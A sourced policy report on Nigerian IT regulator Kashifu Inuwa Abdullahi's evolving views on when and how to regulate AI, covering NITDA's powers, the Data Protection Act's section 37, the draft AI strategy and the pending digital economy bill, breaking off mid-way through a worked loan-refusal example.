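# Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi on how and when Nigeria should regulate AI

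## Who Abdullahi is, and what rules Nigeria already has for AI

Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi is the director-general of Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the federal body that develops and regulates information technology. Abdullahi believes that regulation should not stifle innovation and that regulators must understand a technology before making rules for it. Since January 2026, Abdullahi has also argued that Nigeria should regulate AI early. These views matter in practice because a bill before the National Assembly, Nigeria's federal legislature, would make NITDA the country's main AI regulator.

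### The agency and its head

A presidential spokesman, Garba Shehu, announced Abdullahi's appointment as director-general of NITDA on 20 August 2019, according to Technext's *Meet Kashifu Abdullahi, NITDA's Newly Appointed Director General* (2019). His predecessor, Isa Pantami, was leaving to become a minister. Abdullahi was 39 and already worked at NITDA. He was a principal officer of the Central Bank of Nigeria, on secondment as Pantami's technical assistant, according to Daily Trust's *Abdullahi takes over from Pantami at NITDA*. He had earlier worked at Galaxy Backbone, the state-owned company that supplies networks to government.

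Abdullahi's background is in engineering. An official biography, JICA's *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, CCIE*, lists a computer science degree from Abubakar Tafawa Balewa University in Bauchi and a post as technology architect at the Central Bank. CCIE stands for Cisco Certified Internetwork Expert, an advanced qualification in computer networking. Abdullahi was the first person in Nigeria's public sector to hold it, according to ICEGOV's conference biography, *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi*. Neither biography mentions legal training. This background may partly explain why Abdullahi stresses that regulators should know the technology, though no source makes this connection.

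President Bola Tinubu later gave Abdullahi a second term, as TechCabal's *Tinubu reappoints NITDA Director and new special adviser on technology* reported. Abdullahi was still in the post in September 2026, when allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026) covered their talk on cloud infrastructure. The law limits a director-general to two four-year terms, so this one should end in 2027. Even if the bill passed now, a successor would probably do most of the regulating under it.

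NITDA's powers come from the *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007). Section 6 makes the agency responsible for creating a framework for regulating information technology, issuing guidelines on its use in the public and private sectors, and advising the government, including on new legislation. The same section also gives NITDA the job of promoting the industry, including a duty to introduce "appropriate regulatory policies and incentives to encourage private sector investment". NITDA's *Regulations* page likewise describes the agency's role as developing the technology "through the use of regulatory instruments". Speaking up for innovation is therefore part of Abdullahi's job under the Act, and the speeches alone cannot show how much of this support is personal conviction.

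Anyone who fails to comply with NITDA's guidelines and standards commits an offence under section 17 of the Act. A first offence carries a fine of 200,000 naira, a year in prison, or both, and later offences carry up to 500,000 naira and three years. The fines are trivial for a bank or a telecoms company, but the prison terms matter more because a company's chief executive is also liable unless they can prove that the breach happened without their knowledge or consent.

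Public institutions must also get NITDA's clearance for their IT projects, which is the nearest thing Nigeria has to a general check on government AI before it goes into use. The evidence on how well clearance works is mixed. Both official biographies credit the clearance programme under Abdullahi with saving the government more than 312 billion naira, but neither explains the figure. Adetokunbo Abiola's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (allAfrica, 2026) cites NITDA's own analysis, which found that more than 56% of government IT projects fail to meet expectations because of flaws in procurement, design and implementation. These claims can both be true, since a clearance process can save money and still let weak projects through, but the failure rate is more worrying for anybody who hopes to use clearance as a safeguard on AI.

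### The rules so far

NITDA issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation (NDPR) on 25 January 2019 under Pantami, seven months before Abdullahi took over. Pantami signed the statement that explained its fines, one tier of which was 1% of a firm's annual gross revenue or 2 million naira, whichever was greater. Many of the regulation's concepts follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as the law firm Hunton noted in *Nigeria Issues New Data Protection Regulation*. An organisation could process personal data only on one of five legal grounds, such as the person's consent or the performance of a contract.

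The NDPR was subsidiary legislation that NITDA made under section 32 of its founding Act, as the Nigerian law firm Templars (2020) explained. It bound those it covered, but it rested on NITDA's rule-making power, not on a data protection statute. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Nigeria*, it lapsed on 20 March 2025, when the present data protection regulator issued a directive to replace it.

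**The draft AI policy (2023).** Nigeria made its first attempt at an AI policy under Abdullahi. NITDA called for volunteers in October 2022, received 351 applications from Nigeria and abroad, and chose 63 experts to write a text with its staff. Abdullahi announced the first draft in March 2023, according to ITPulse's *National Policy on Artificial Intelligence ready for transmission to Federal Executive Council* (2023). It was to go to the ministry and then to the Federal Executive Council, the president's cabinet, for approval. NITDA's spokesperson, Hadiza Umar, later said in TechDigest's *Code of Practice For ChatGPT, Others will soon be ready* that the policy was still waiting for that approval. In August 2023 the communications ministry announced that it would expand the draft, which has no legal force, into a full national strategy, according to *AI Watch*, a tracker by the law firm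 White & Case.

The Nigeria Data Protection Act (NDPA), which the president signed in June 2023, is the strongest law that Nigeria can currently apply to AI in general. It put data protection into statute and gave enforcement to a separate body, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC). Vincent Olatunji began leading the bureau that preceded the commission in February 2022 and went on to head the commission itself.

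The JICA biography states that Abdullahi's work at NITDA led to the creation of the NDPC. In an April 2025 interview, United Nations University's *Know the Expert: Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi*, Abdullahi made the narrower claim that NITDA "initiated and supported the enactment" of the Act. The narrower claim is easier to accept, because the regulation came from Pantami's time and the statute from the National Assembly. NITDA no longer polices personal data, and another agency enforces the law Abdullahi refers to when discussing data protection today.

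Section 37, the part of the Act most directly relevant to AI, gives people a right not to have software alone decide something about them from their personal data, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but even then a person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

Section 37 of the Act covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, about a person, with serious consequences. A chatbot that gives out wrong information falls outside it, and so, on its wording, does a loan officer who follows a software score, provided the officer really decides. Godwin Agaba Ochube, in allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), argues that the Act governs what happens to data but not what AI systems do with it, so that profiling and automated bias largely escape. This seems to understate the Act's reach, since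 Section 37 applies to decisions as well as data. White & Case seem to overstate it when they write that the Act always requires human intervention when somebody deploys an AI system.

Compliance is also a problem. The NDPC, which enforces the rules, found in its annual report for 2024 that many organisations seem to disregard the requirement to involve a human in the decision. It called the practice "quite notorious in credit scoring" (quoted in Glory Chidera Madueke, *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy*, allAfrica, 2026).

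**The AI code of practice (unfinished).** Umar said NITDA had begun to draft a code of practice for AI systems such as ChatGPT, in the same undated interview in which they described the AI policy as unapproved. Umar thought Nigeria could learn from European and American codes but could not adopt them because its situation was different. Abiola still described the code as a draft at the end of October 2026.

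The code of practice is unfinished, so it binds nobody. If NITDA finishes it, the code might be legally binding despite its name, because NITDA could issue it as a guideline under the 2007 Act, and breaching a NITDA guideline is an offence. It is unclear whether a court would treat a "code of practice" that way. Of the instruments described here, it is the only one NITDA could complete without waiting for the National Assembly.

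**The National AI Strategy (2024–2025).** The ministry held a four-day workshop in April 2024 and published a draft, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), that August. Sources disagree about what happened next. *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (Ozibo, 2025) reports a launch in Lagos in April 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* dates its publication to 19 September 2025 and calls the text a "living document". In March 2026, *Tijani: FG Pushes Local Language AI Model* (Emenike, 2026) reported that final approval from the National Assembly was still a few weeks away, and White & Case still describes the strategy as a draft.

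The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a NITDA unit, has the September 2025 version on its website, so it is safest to treat the strategy as published policy. Emenike may have confused it with the digital economy bill, which did need the Assembly's vote. Whether or not it is final, a strategy creates no duties for companies.

IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* lists a set of national AI principles and a risk management framework among the ministry's proposals in the 2024 draft. The draft sorts risks into economic, ethical, societal and model risks, and borrows a cycle from the US standards institute NIST in which an organisation identifies, assesses, mitigates, monitors and reviews each risk. The ministry also proposes a regulatory body for AI, which OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026) describes as independent. NITDA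 would fit that description awkwardly, because the president appoints its director-general and can remove them on the minister's recommendation.

The strategy is also more the minister's document than Abdullahi's. In its closing pages, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) credits Bosun Tijani, the communications minister, with conceiving it and Olubunmi Ajala, who directs the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, with modelling it. Abdullahi is not among the roughly 150 contributors it lists, who include staff of NITDA, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Huawei.

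**Nigeria has no AI statute yet.** Ochube wrote in June 2026 that the country had "no binding, AI-specific statute". THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported that a month later Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee on ICT and cybersecurity, said the digital economy bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks. By early December 2026 no report had appeared that the bill had passed or that the president had signed it. This is consistent with Abiola's account from late October, in which banks already use AI to detect fraud but nothing obliges them to audit a model against local fraud patterns before they switch it on.

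Nigeria has no AI statute, but White & Case point to laws on cybercrime, consumer protection, copyright and telecommunications that apply to AI within their own fields. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 rules on "robo-advisers", firms that give investment advice by algorithm, come closest to a true AI rule. These firms must test their tools for error and bias before launch, tell clients in writing about the algorithms' limits and risks, and report to the commission every quarter.

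### Who was speaking

Most of what the public knows of Abdullahi's views comes from short press reports of his speeches. Reporters paraphrase heavily and quote only occasional phrases, and full texts are rare. They variously call him "Kashifu Inuwa", "Inuwa" and "Kashifu Abdullahi".

The larger difficulty is that other people delivered some of the speeches that carry Abdullahi's name. Emmanuel Edet read the October 2024 speech to a fintech audience on Abdullahi's behalf, and Aristotle Onumo read the May 2026 speech on the civil service. A text that a director-general sends with a deputy is decent evidence of the position the office wanted to take, but weaker evidence of Abdullahi's own wording, since staff may have drafted it and the deputy may have added to it.

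In April 2026 Abdullahi in turn stood in for Tijani, at a workshop in Abuja on technical standards, and said that Nigeria had moved beyond designing AI policy and was now working on guidelines and regulatory frameworks. Eseaga (2026), in *Digital Economy Bill will Deepen AI, Cloud Adoption*, first notes that Abdullahi was representing the minister, then attributes point after point to him with "Inuwa stressed". Readers cannot tell which remarks were the minister's message and which were Abdullahi's own. Such statements count as the government's position, which Abdullahi was willing to present, but they cannot by themselves establish what he thinks.

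The United Nations University interview is the main exception, because it includes Abdullahi's answers in full. But the interview is about a conference on digital government, and Abdullahi mentions AI several times without discussing when or how to regulate it.

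## When to regulate AI, and by what kind of rule

Abdullahi's argument about when to regulate AI is spread across speeches and interviews from 2022 to 2026. Abdullahi called for understanding a technology before regulating it, and later called for regulating early. Whether these positions are consistent depends partly on what kind of rule Abdullahi had in mind each time.

### The traffic light

In September 2022 Abdullahi told a session of the Global AI Summit in Riyadh that governments should not write laws from "armchair theory" but "co-create" them with "the ecosystem", because AI was new and still changing. "You cannot regulate what you don't know," Abdullahi said, and compared regulating to installing a traffic light, which requires understanding the traffic. Tech and Biz, IT Edge News and TVC News carried these remarks. One newspaper dropped the "not" from the sentence about armchair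 theory, which reverses its meaning and contradicts the rest of the passage.

The "ecosystem" seems to include people outside the technology companies. Abdullahi worried that a small group of engineers with a "techy mindset" would build systems that courts and recruiters would use, and he asked how the community could help create the laws.

The traffic light comparison implies that regulators need knowledge before they act, which does not always mean waiting. Engineers usually count the cars at a junction before they put up a light, but planners also forecast traffic for roads that have not opened. The comparison leaves out the accidents that happen while engineers are counting. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this timing problem in 1980: early on, regulators know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, people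 depend on it too much to change it easily.

Abdullahi partly addressed this problem in the same speech, in Riyadh. He said self-regulation by companies was not enough because they mostly design it in other jurisdictions. He also said AI was still "narrow", meaning good only at particular tasks, but that nobody would be able to control it once it became superintelligent. This is a reason to act before the technology matures. He wanted codes and standards for anybody who designs systems that make decisions for the government. He therefore supported some rules before anybody fully understood AI, though according to Tech and Biz, he thought nobody could create the right regulation yet and that it would have to evolve.

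It is less clear how far NITDA followed its own advice. In Riyadh, Abdullahi pointed to Nigeria's code of practice for online platforms, which aims to make whatever is illegal offline illegal online too. NITDA had released that code as a draft for public comment on 13 June 2022, according to Templars' *The Draft Code of Practice for Interactive Computer Service Platforms/Internet Intermediaries* (2022). Companies have less influence when they comment on a draft than when they help write it.

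The Startup Bill, which set out a framework for technology startups, is a better example of what Abdullahi was recommending. Templars' *"Start-Up" Bill Passes 2nd Reading* (2022) describes it as a joint initiative of the government and the Nigerian tech community. Abdullahi praised it in the same month as the Riyadh speech, in Digital Times Nigeria's *Startup Bill Will Grow Nigeria's Tech Ecosystem, Says NITDA DG* (2022). But the bill mostly supported startups, and an industry is more willing to help write a law that supports it than one that restrains it.

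### Rules that create a market

Abdullahi's best-known claim about regulation predates Riyadh and has little to do with AI. In February 2022 he told the head of the telecoms company Airtel Nigeria that NITDA's regulation was "not to stifle innovation" but to "level the field for innovations to thrive". ITPulse's *Regulations are not effort to stifle innovation, says NITDA DG* (2022) names no particular regulation that he was defending, and the only subject it mentions is how companies use personal data.

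Abdullahi was more specific at a forum for chief executives in Lagos in July 2023, where he named the blockchain policy, the AI policy and the NDPR, according to Techeconomy's *NITDA's Regulation Not to Stifle Innovation, Inuwa Clarifies* (2023). Of these, only the NDPR placed legal duties on companies, and the NDPA had just overtaken it. So NITDA had no binding AI rule against which to test the claim.

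At the same forum Abdullahi set out four objectives for any NITDA rule:

- create a market, or make products and services available locally
- protect consumers
- enable innovation
- improve the delivery of services

Abdullahi added that the government might need to withdraw and replace a policy that did not support the industry. This commitment is useful because critics can hold NITDA to it. But the objectives can conflict. For example, a safety test that protects borrowers from a bad credit-scoring system also delays the company selling it. Abdullahi spoke of a balance but did not say which objective should take priority.

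Banking offers the best example of a rule that creates a market. In TechCabal's *NITDA's Kashifu Inuwa sees small language models as Africa's entry into AI* (2025), Abdullahi said that the cashless policy, the central bank's push to move payments away from cash, "made Nigeria a fintech hub". The central bank pressed banks to digitise, the banks' systems had gaps, and technology companies built products to fill them. Leadership reported that Abdullahi made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that requirements to process certain financial transactions inside Nigeria could create demand for local infrastructure.

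This mechanism is plausible, but the example supports a narrower conclusion than Abdullahi drew from it. In the same interview, he said that the cashless policy had strained the banks and that some were still struggling six months after upgrading their systems. The policy also created demand directly, by making banks buy technology. Most proposed AI rules would restrict what companies can sell and help the market only indirectly, for instance if customers trusted a tested product more.

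NITDA's proposal to replace its founding Act was a harder test of the claim. In March 2021 Abdullahi told lawmakers that the law urgently needed revision to keep up with technology, according to *NITDA Amendment Bill and Nigeria's tech sector*, an opinion piece in The Guardian Nigeria. Quartz reported that when details of the draft came out later that year, founders and investors feared it would stifle innovation.

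The bill would have let NITDA license products, service providers and platforms, and test technology before anyone in Nigeria adopted it. The main objections, according to Nairametrics, were that NITDA would duplicate the telecoms regulator's work and that companies would face more levies. The objection to levies was partly a complaint about existing law, since the 2007 Act already imposed a levy of 1% of pre-tax profit on companies with turnover of at least 100 million naira.

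NITDA heard these objections early. The council that registers computer professionals condemned the bill at NITDA's stakeholder meeting on 18 February 2022, according to THISDAY's *The Proposed NITDA Bill May Create Ambiguity for ICT* (2022). ITPulse published Abdullahi's remark about not stifling innovation three days after the meeting.

The National Assembly called a public hearing that December, and 14 of the 31 submissions opposed the bill, according to Nda-Isaiah's *NITDA Pushes For New Act To Regulate Tech Sector, Levy 1% Tax*. The hearing stalled because neither Abdullahi nor Pantami, by then the minister, attended. Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group, complained that lawmakers had given short notice and had not published the bill's text, as TechCabal's *Nigeria's House of Assembly adjourns public hearing on controversial NITDA bill* reported. NITDA was not solely to blame,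 since lawmakers ran the hearing, but it was a poor example of co-creation three months after Riyadh.

Abdullahi does not seem to have answered the specific objections. The reports of his statements in February 2022 and July 2023 contain no reply on licences, the levy or overlapping powers. NITDA argued in general terms that the 2007 Act was out of date and that a new one would foster innovation. Pantami did answer one objection, denying in Voice of Nigeria's *Nigeria Denies Stripping NCC of its Powers* that the bill would take powers from the telecoms regulator.

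In September 2026 Abdullahi did address a related complaint, that regulators see technology companies as a source of revenue. *NITDA Pushes Single Regulatory Interface To Attract Digital Investment* (Ojuokaiye, 2026) quotes Abdullahi as saying, "NITDA does not charge for its regulations." That may be true of individual regulations, but larger companies still owe the levy under the 2007 Act.

### Strict rules and benchmarks

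Abdullahi divides regulation into two kinds. Rule-based regulation sets strict requirements for companies. In non-rule-based regulation, the industry leads the work and measures it against established benchmarks. Abdullahi explained the distinction at a conference on digital infrastructure, which The Guardian Nigeria's *NITDA urges local data centres to scale up capabilities* covered in 2025. He had made the same distinction in July 2023, when he said the government favoured non-rule-based regulation because it let NITDA work with companies.

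Neither report gives an AI example, so the following two are illustrations and not Abdullahi's own:

- **Rule-based:** a bank must have an employee review every loan refusal that an AI system recommends, and pays a fine if it does not.
- **Non-rule-based:** companies that make speech recognition software agree with NITDA on a target accuracy for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Each company decides how to reach it and publishes its results.

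Benchmarks suit a regulator that is still learning. To write the bank rule well, NITDA would need to know how loan officers use the software and whether a human review catches its mistakes. To set the speech benchmark, it would need a good test but not knowledge of how the software works. But a bad test can mislead everybody, because a system could reach the target on clear studio recordings and then fail on a noisy phone line.

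The reports of both speeches do not specify what happens to a company that misses the benchmark, which matters more than whether the approach is called "non-rule-based". If nothing happens, the benchmark is voluntary. If companies also choose the benchmark themselves, the arrangement is close to the self-regulation that Abdullahi called insufficient in Riyadh. If NITDA issues the benchmark as a formal standard, backed by the criminal penalties in the 2007 Act, the approach becomes a strict rule about results.

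Abdullahi repeated the argument from Riyadh in the same 2025 remarks, when Nigeria had been working on AI policy for more than two years. "Before we regulate anything, we need to be aware of the landscape," they said, adding that a regulator needs data and must be able to adapt quickly.

### The January 2026 interview

Bloomberg interviewed Abdullahi in January 2026, when the government expected the National Assembly to pass the digital economy bill by the end of March. Developing Telecoms' *Nigeria leading the way on AI regulation in Africa* republished the main quotations from the interview, and WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* repeated one of them on 13 January.

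Abdullahi said Nigeria should regulate AI early, while banks, government and private companies were still adopting it, and should set "safeguards and guardrails" so that "if there are bad actors, you can easily detect and contain them". Abdullahi also said regulation should involve "influencing market, economic and societal behaviour so people can build AI for good", as well as issuing commands. In July 2023, Abdullahi described NITDA's interventions in very similar terms, as a way to influence business, social and market behaviour.

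The word "early" comes from reporters' summaries, not from Abdullahi's published quotations. APA News wrote that the legislation would regulate AI early "rather than retroactively". ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations* reported that safeguards would let regulators spot risks and prevent harmful uses before they spread. The summaries agree, but they appear to describe the same interview, so neither independently confirms the other. Abdullahi's most direct quotation on timing, "You cannot be ahead of innovation," suggests the opposite.

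The argument for guardrails is partly sound, because a law that defines what companies may do with AI gives officials a standard for judging suspicious uses. But officials still have to find the violations. A bank could use a prohibited scoring system for years if nobody inspected it, so catching misuse "easily", as Abdullahi puts it, depends on NITDA having inspectors, access to records and people who can interpret them. The phrase "bad actors" also leaves out well-meaning companies whose systems do harm by accident, and these may be harder to spot because they aren't trying to do anything wrong.

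### Does "understand first" conflict with "regulate early"?

The two principles conflict only if AI causes harm before regulators understand it. That is hard to judge in Nigeria, where WeeTracker put AI adoption at 8.7%, mostly in large companies. There was little AI use to study in January 2026, which is a reason to wait, but it is also easier to change how AI is used before it becomes widespread.

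Abdullahi's views on acting early and on understanding AI first can be read as consistent. The National Assembly could pass a broad statute now to establish the legal powers, and NITDA could write the detailed technical rules later, as it learns. The National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) fits this reading fairly well, since it leaves the sorting of AI systems into risk levels to later regulations and directs NITDA to consult the industry about emerging trends. The reading also fits Abdullahi's remark in Riyadh that the right regulation would have to evolve, and it explains how he could support a bill in January 2026 while saying that nobody can be ahead of innovation.

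This reading has two weaknesses. The bill's general duties and fines would apply before the detailed rules are written, so companies would have to judge their own level of risk in the meantime. Under the bill, NITDA also "may" publish draft regulations for comment but does not have to. It could therefore write the detailed rules, which require the most knowledge of the technology, without the co-creation that Abdullahi called for in 2022.

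There is a case that Abdullahi's position changed. In 2022 they said that the right regulation was not yet possible, and in 2023 that the government preferred non-rule-based regulation. In May 2025 they told TechCabal that Africa should not "rush into" AI and should watch others experiment, although they were talking about spending on computing infrastructure, not law. Eight months later they were promoting a statute with fines and powers to suspend AI systems. The spread of AI through finance and government could justify the change. Another possible explanation is that the bill would make Abdullahi's own agency the regulator, which any agency head would have a reason to welcome, though no source shows that this influenced them.

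The first reading seems stronger. Abdullahi was pressing lawmakers for an urgent change in the law in March 2021, before any of the statements about understanding first. In Riyadh, Abdullahi also warned about losing control of AI. The kind of rule Abdullahi emphasises does seem to have changed, from benchmarks agreed with industry to duties that NITDA can enforce. The first regulations under the bill would be better evidence than further speeches, particularly if NITDA published what it had learned about AI use in Nigeria before setting the risk levels.

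Since January the government has moved more slowly than Abdullahi wanted, and there was still no law by the end of March. In July 2026 the communications ministry ordered NITDA, the NDPC and the telecoms regulator to suspend new internet-related regulations while it developed a single framework, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria unifies digital regulation framework*. The order concerned online platforms and other issues that cut across the digital economy, and it is unclear whether it would stop NITDA from issuing AI rules.

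### Global, African and national rules

Abdullahi called for common global frameworks for AI in Riyadh, according to IT Edge News. Abdullahi did not say which body should write them or how a country like Nigeria would influence them. Abdullahi has also complained that self-regulation mostly comes from other jurisdictions, and a global rule written without African governments would have much the same fault.

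Abdullahi addressed this problem in the October 2024 speech that Emmanuel Edet, a NITDA director, read on his behalf. According to *Why Africa must be fully involved in AI regulation* (Akintaro, 2024), he argued that American, Chinese and European rules reflect local priorities, and that Lagos and Nairobi face different problems from Silicon Valley. He said African countries should therefore help write the global rules and form alliances with other countries of the Global South. He also called for investment in African researchers and AI companies, partly so that the continent could contribute to global standards. These positions are consistent with the Riyadh speech if the common rules are general enough for countries to apply them differently.

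By 2026 Abdullahi was talking more about practical coordination, much of it about data and cloud computing. The newspaper Leadership reported that Abdullahi called for a "federated" approach in which African countries would pool resources for cloud infrastructure, and warned that without unified regulatory frameworks the continent would remain exposed to foreign providers' decisions.

In September, Abdullahi spoke in person at a regulatory roundtable at ITW Data Cloud Africa, an industry event. Ojuokaiye's fuller account describes his call for a single framework mainly for Nigeria, though the title of Idowu (2026), *NITDA calls for unified regulatory framework to boost tech Investment in Africa*, could suggest a proposal for a continental AI law. Abdullahi wanted Nigerian government agencies to stop sending investors from one office to another. A central body would set broad digital standards,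 and each sector's regulator would apply them. His example was a Central Bank circular on cloud computing, based on NITDA's framework, which spared banks from seeking separate approvals.

This would address the old complaint about overlapping regulators. But if NITDA set the standards, it would gain much of the influence that critics of its 2021 bill had objected to. The arrangement would work only if the Central Bank, the telecoms regulator and the NDPC accepted those standards.

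Abdullahi also proposed that African countries share common standards on interoperability, trust and security, mainly for moving data across borders. Countries could then recognise each other's compliance checks, so a company approved in Kenya would not have to repeat the whole process in Nigeria. The same method could work for AI audits, though Ojuokaiye does not report Abdullahi proposing that. Each country would have to trust the others' inspectors, because a company could seek approval wherever the checks were weakest.

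## Risks, accountability and data protection as a starting point

Since 2024, Abdullahi has named several harms that AI rules should prevent, and they tend to match his audience. He spoke of unfair algorithms at a fintech conference, lost trust at a data privacy workshop, accountability when addressing civil servants, and crime at a cybersecurity conference. Most of his remedies are investments or general standards, and few are duties for the companies that build or use AI.

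### The risks Abdullahi names

In an October 2024 speech that Emmanuel Edet read for him at Nigeria Fintech Week, Abdullahi raised the effect of biased algorithms on job placement and credit approvals, according to BusinessDay. The speech also called for an African voice in global rules and investment in African AI developers, but these measures would do little for someone refused credit by a Lagos lender.

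Abdullahi was more specific in a video address to the InnovateAI conference in Lagos, saying that most models learn from non-African data and so show bias against local dialects, cultures and groups. Nigeria Communications Week covered the address in an undated report, *DG NITDA Reaffirms FG Commitment to Responsible, Inclusive AI*. "We cannot just patch it," Abdullahi said of such a model. Developers would have to retrain it on representative local data, which requires computing infrastructure in Nigeria. A country that only rents a model may be unable to retrain it, so the problem of bias is tied to dependence on foreign systems. Ibeh reported a similar call for African countries to build their own datasets and computing infrastructure.

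Local data would help most where a model has been trained on few examples of Nigerian speech or names. It would help less with credit, because if Nigerian banks have seldom lent to traders who deal in cash, a model trained only on Nigerian loan records may keep rejecting their applications.

Oluka's *Kashifu Inuwa* (2026) covers a January 2026 data privacy workshop, convened by the US State Department, where Abdullahi argued that without trust, innovation slows, adoption stalls and costs rise. The proposed answer was to work on data protection, AI governance and cybersecurity together. This argument for safeguards is mostly economic, and it has a gap, since people can trust a system that treats them badly. For example, a lending app could be popular and still score its users unfairly.

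The May 2026 speech on the civil service, which Aristotle Onumo read for Abdullahi, deals most directly with accountability. Its central line, as quoted in Oluka's *Inuwa Calls for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), is "At the end of the day, someone must remain accountable." Abdullahi wanted every ministry and agency to write an internal AI policy that sets limits on the technology, because public institutions must answer for its failures. His example was NITDA, where software scans letters at the gate, sends each one to an officer according to its keywords, and flags officers who take too long to deal with their letters.

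"Someone" is too vague even for this simple system. If the software sends an urgent letter to the wrong officer, it could report that officer for the delay. The officer, the system's manager or the supplier might be at fault, and Oluka does not say which of them Abdullahi would hold responsible. The 2025 bill would go further by requiring organisations to make a specific individual or entity responsible.

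Glory Chidera Madueke adds in allAfrica that an agency using an outside company's model can answer for a decision only if it can examine how the model reached it, so its contract should guarantee that access. NITDA will face this problem too, because its AI roadmap, according to Madueke, includes the possibility of using generative AI for preliminary drafts of regulatory texts.

In October 2026, Abdullahi told a conference in Abuja that criminals were using AI to produce convincing voices, videos and pictures, according to *FG seeks national cybersecurity architecture to tackle AI threats* (Nnamani, 2026). He proposed minimum security standards for public and private organisations and was considering minimum spending requirements. NITDA was also working with the National Assembly and the National Security Adviser's office on a review of the Cybercrime Act.

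These measures fit attacks on computer systems better than attacks on people, although Abdullahi recognised that criminals increasingly target people. Adetokunbo Abiola describes a typical case in allAfrica. Scammers laid a cloned voice over a genuine video of the influencer Martins Vincent Otse and promised viewers up to $1,000 a month for chatting online. Faster removal by the platform or a quick way to freeze the scammers' accounts might have helped, but even excellent security at a bank could not have stopped the video.

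Abiola also points to a warning that NITDA, rather than Abdullahi personally, issued on 5 October. The agency told Nigerians not to give AI platforms their national identity numbers or bank verification numbers, which link a person to their bank accounts. The advice is sensible, but it leaves users to protect their own data.

In Riyadh in 2022, Abdullahi said that nobody could control a superintelligent system. No other statement by Abdullahi on losing control of AI is known, nor is any later one on catastrophic risk.

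### Who calls data protection the foundation

Abdullahi does not appear to have publicly called the NDPR a foundation for AI governance. The nearest wording is in the Office of the Deputy Speaker's *Deputy Speaker's Address* (2024), which Nigeria's parliament presented to the Inter-Parliamentary Union that October. It credits the NDPR with having "set the foundation for safeguarding personal data". This refers to data protection, though a reader could easily connect it to AI governance because the sentence follows a remark about regulating AI and other new technologies.

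The NDPC makes the full claim, calling the 2023 Nigeria Data Protection Act (NDPA) the "Foundation for AI Governance". The phrase appears on a slide in Abubakar Mahmud's *Ethics, Regulation, and Responsible AI in Nigeria* and again in the NDPC's account of an AI summit in Katsina in April 2026, where Mahmud represented the head of the commission.

The closest Abdullahi comes to linking AI and data protection in a direct quote is a remark about data, AI and cybersecurity at the January workshop: "None of these can be solved in isolation." The statement in the same article that AI depends on data and data requires privacy is Oluka's paraphrase. In the May speech, Abdullahi added through Onumo that government AI must comply with data protection rules. These remarks suggest that Abdullahi treats data protection as a condition for trustworthy AI, but they don't show that Abdullahi wants AI law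 to grow out of the NDPR.

The NDPR would be an awkward foundation today anyway, because the NDPC no longer applies it. The General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID), which displaced it, came into force on 19 September 2025 after organisations had six months to prepare, according to the NDPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Article 3(3) of the GAID, which Syntegral Legal Practice's *Unlocking GAID 2025* quotes, provides that the commission "shall cease to apply" the NDPR.

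Lawyers disagree about whether that ended the regulation. Syntegral treats the GAID as the regulation's replacement. LawPavilion's *Article 3(3) of the NDPA GAID 2025 Has Not Repealed the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation* argues that the NDPC only chose to stop applying the regulation, and that it remains in force until a competent authority repeals it. The NDPA keeps NITDA's old data rules in force until they are repealed or replaced, so the answer depends largely on whether the GAID counts as a replacement. The dispute matters little for AI, because the rule on automated decisions is in the NDPA itself.

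### The case for starting from data law

Many AI systems run on personal data. Salami and Nwankwo (2024), in *Regulating the privacy aspects of artificial intelligence systems in Nigeria*, call data the "critical raw material" of AI and describe data protection law as a "fertile basis" for assessing it. A lender's scoring model, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a recruiter's CV filter process information about identifiable people. The NDPA therefore already covers them, even without an agreed definition of AI.

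Nigeria also has a working regulator for this law. The NDPC had 38,661 important data controllers and processors on its register in 2025 and carried out 146 investigations that year. Abdullahi worries about foreign systems, and the Act applies to companies outside Nigeria that process the data of people in the country, as Templars' *NDPC Issues the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025) notes. Meta settled its dispute with the commission for $32.8 million, according to Techeconomy.

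Data protection law can also help organisations find problems before launch. An organisation must carry out a data privacy impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Mahmud lists credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on benefits as examples. The organisation describes the system, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and plans how to reduce them. If the risk remains high, the organisation must consult the NDPC, which has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more weeks in complex cases.

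The GAID adds duties for organisations that want to deploy AI, as Mondaq's *Highlights of the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* explains. According to Mahmud, an assessment of an AI system should consider biased outcomes, vulnerable people and how a human can intervene. These duties have applied since September 2025, while the digital economy bill has yet to receive a final vote.

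### A refused loan under section 37

Suppose a market trader in Kano applies for a loan through a phone app. Software scores the trader's bank and phone records and refuses within seconds. Under the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the case could go like this:

1. The trader has to find out that software made the decision. Section 34 lets them ask the lender whether it uses automated decision-making, and what the significance and consequences are. It gives no express right to the reasons behind a score, although Mahmud's slides suggest that citizens can request an explanation.
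2. The decision must rest "solely" on automated processing, as this one does. If an employee had clicked to confirm the refusal, the lender could point to section 65, which defines automated decision-making as "without any human involvement". But the operative text of section 37 does not use that defined term, so a court might still disregard an employee who never opened the file.
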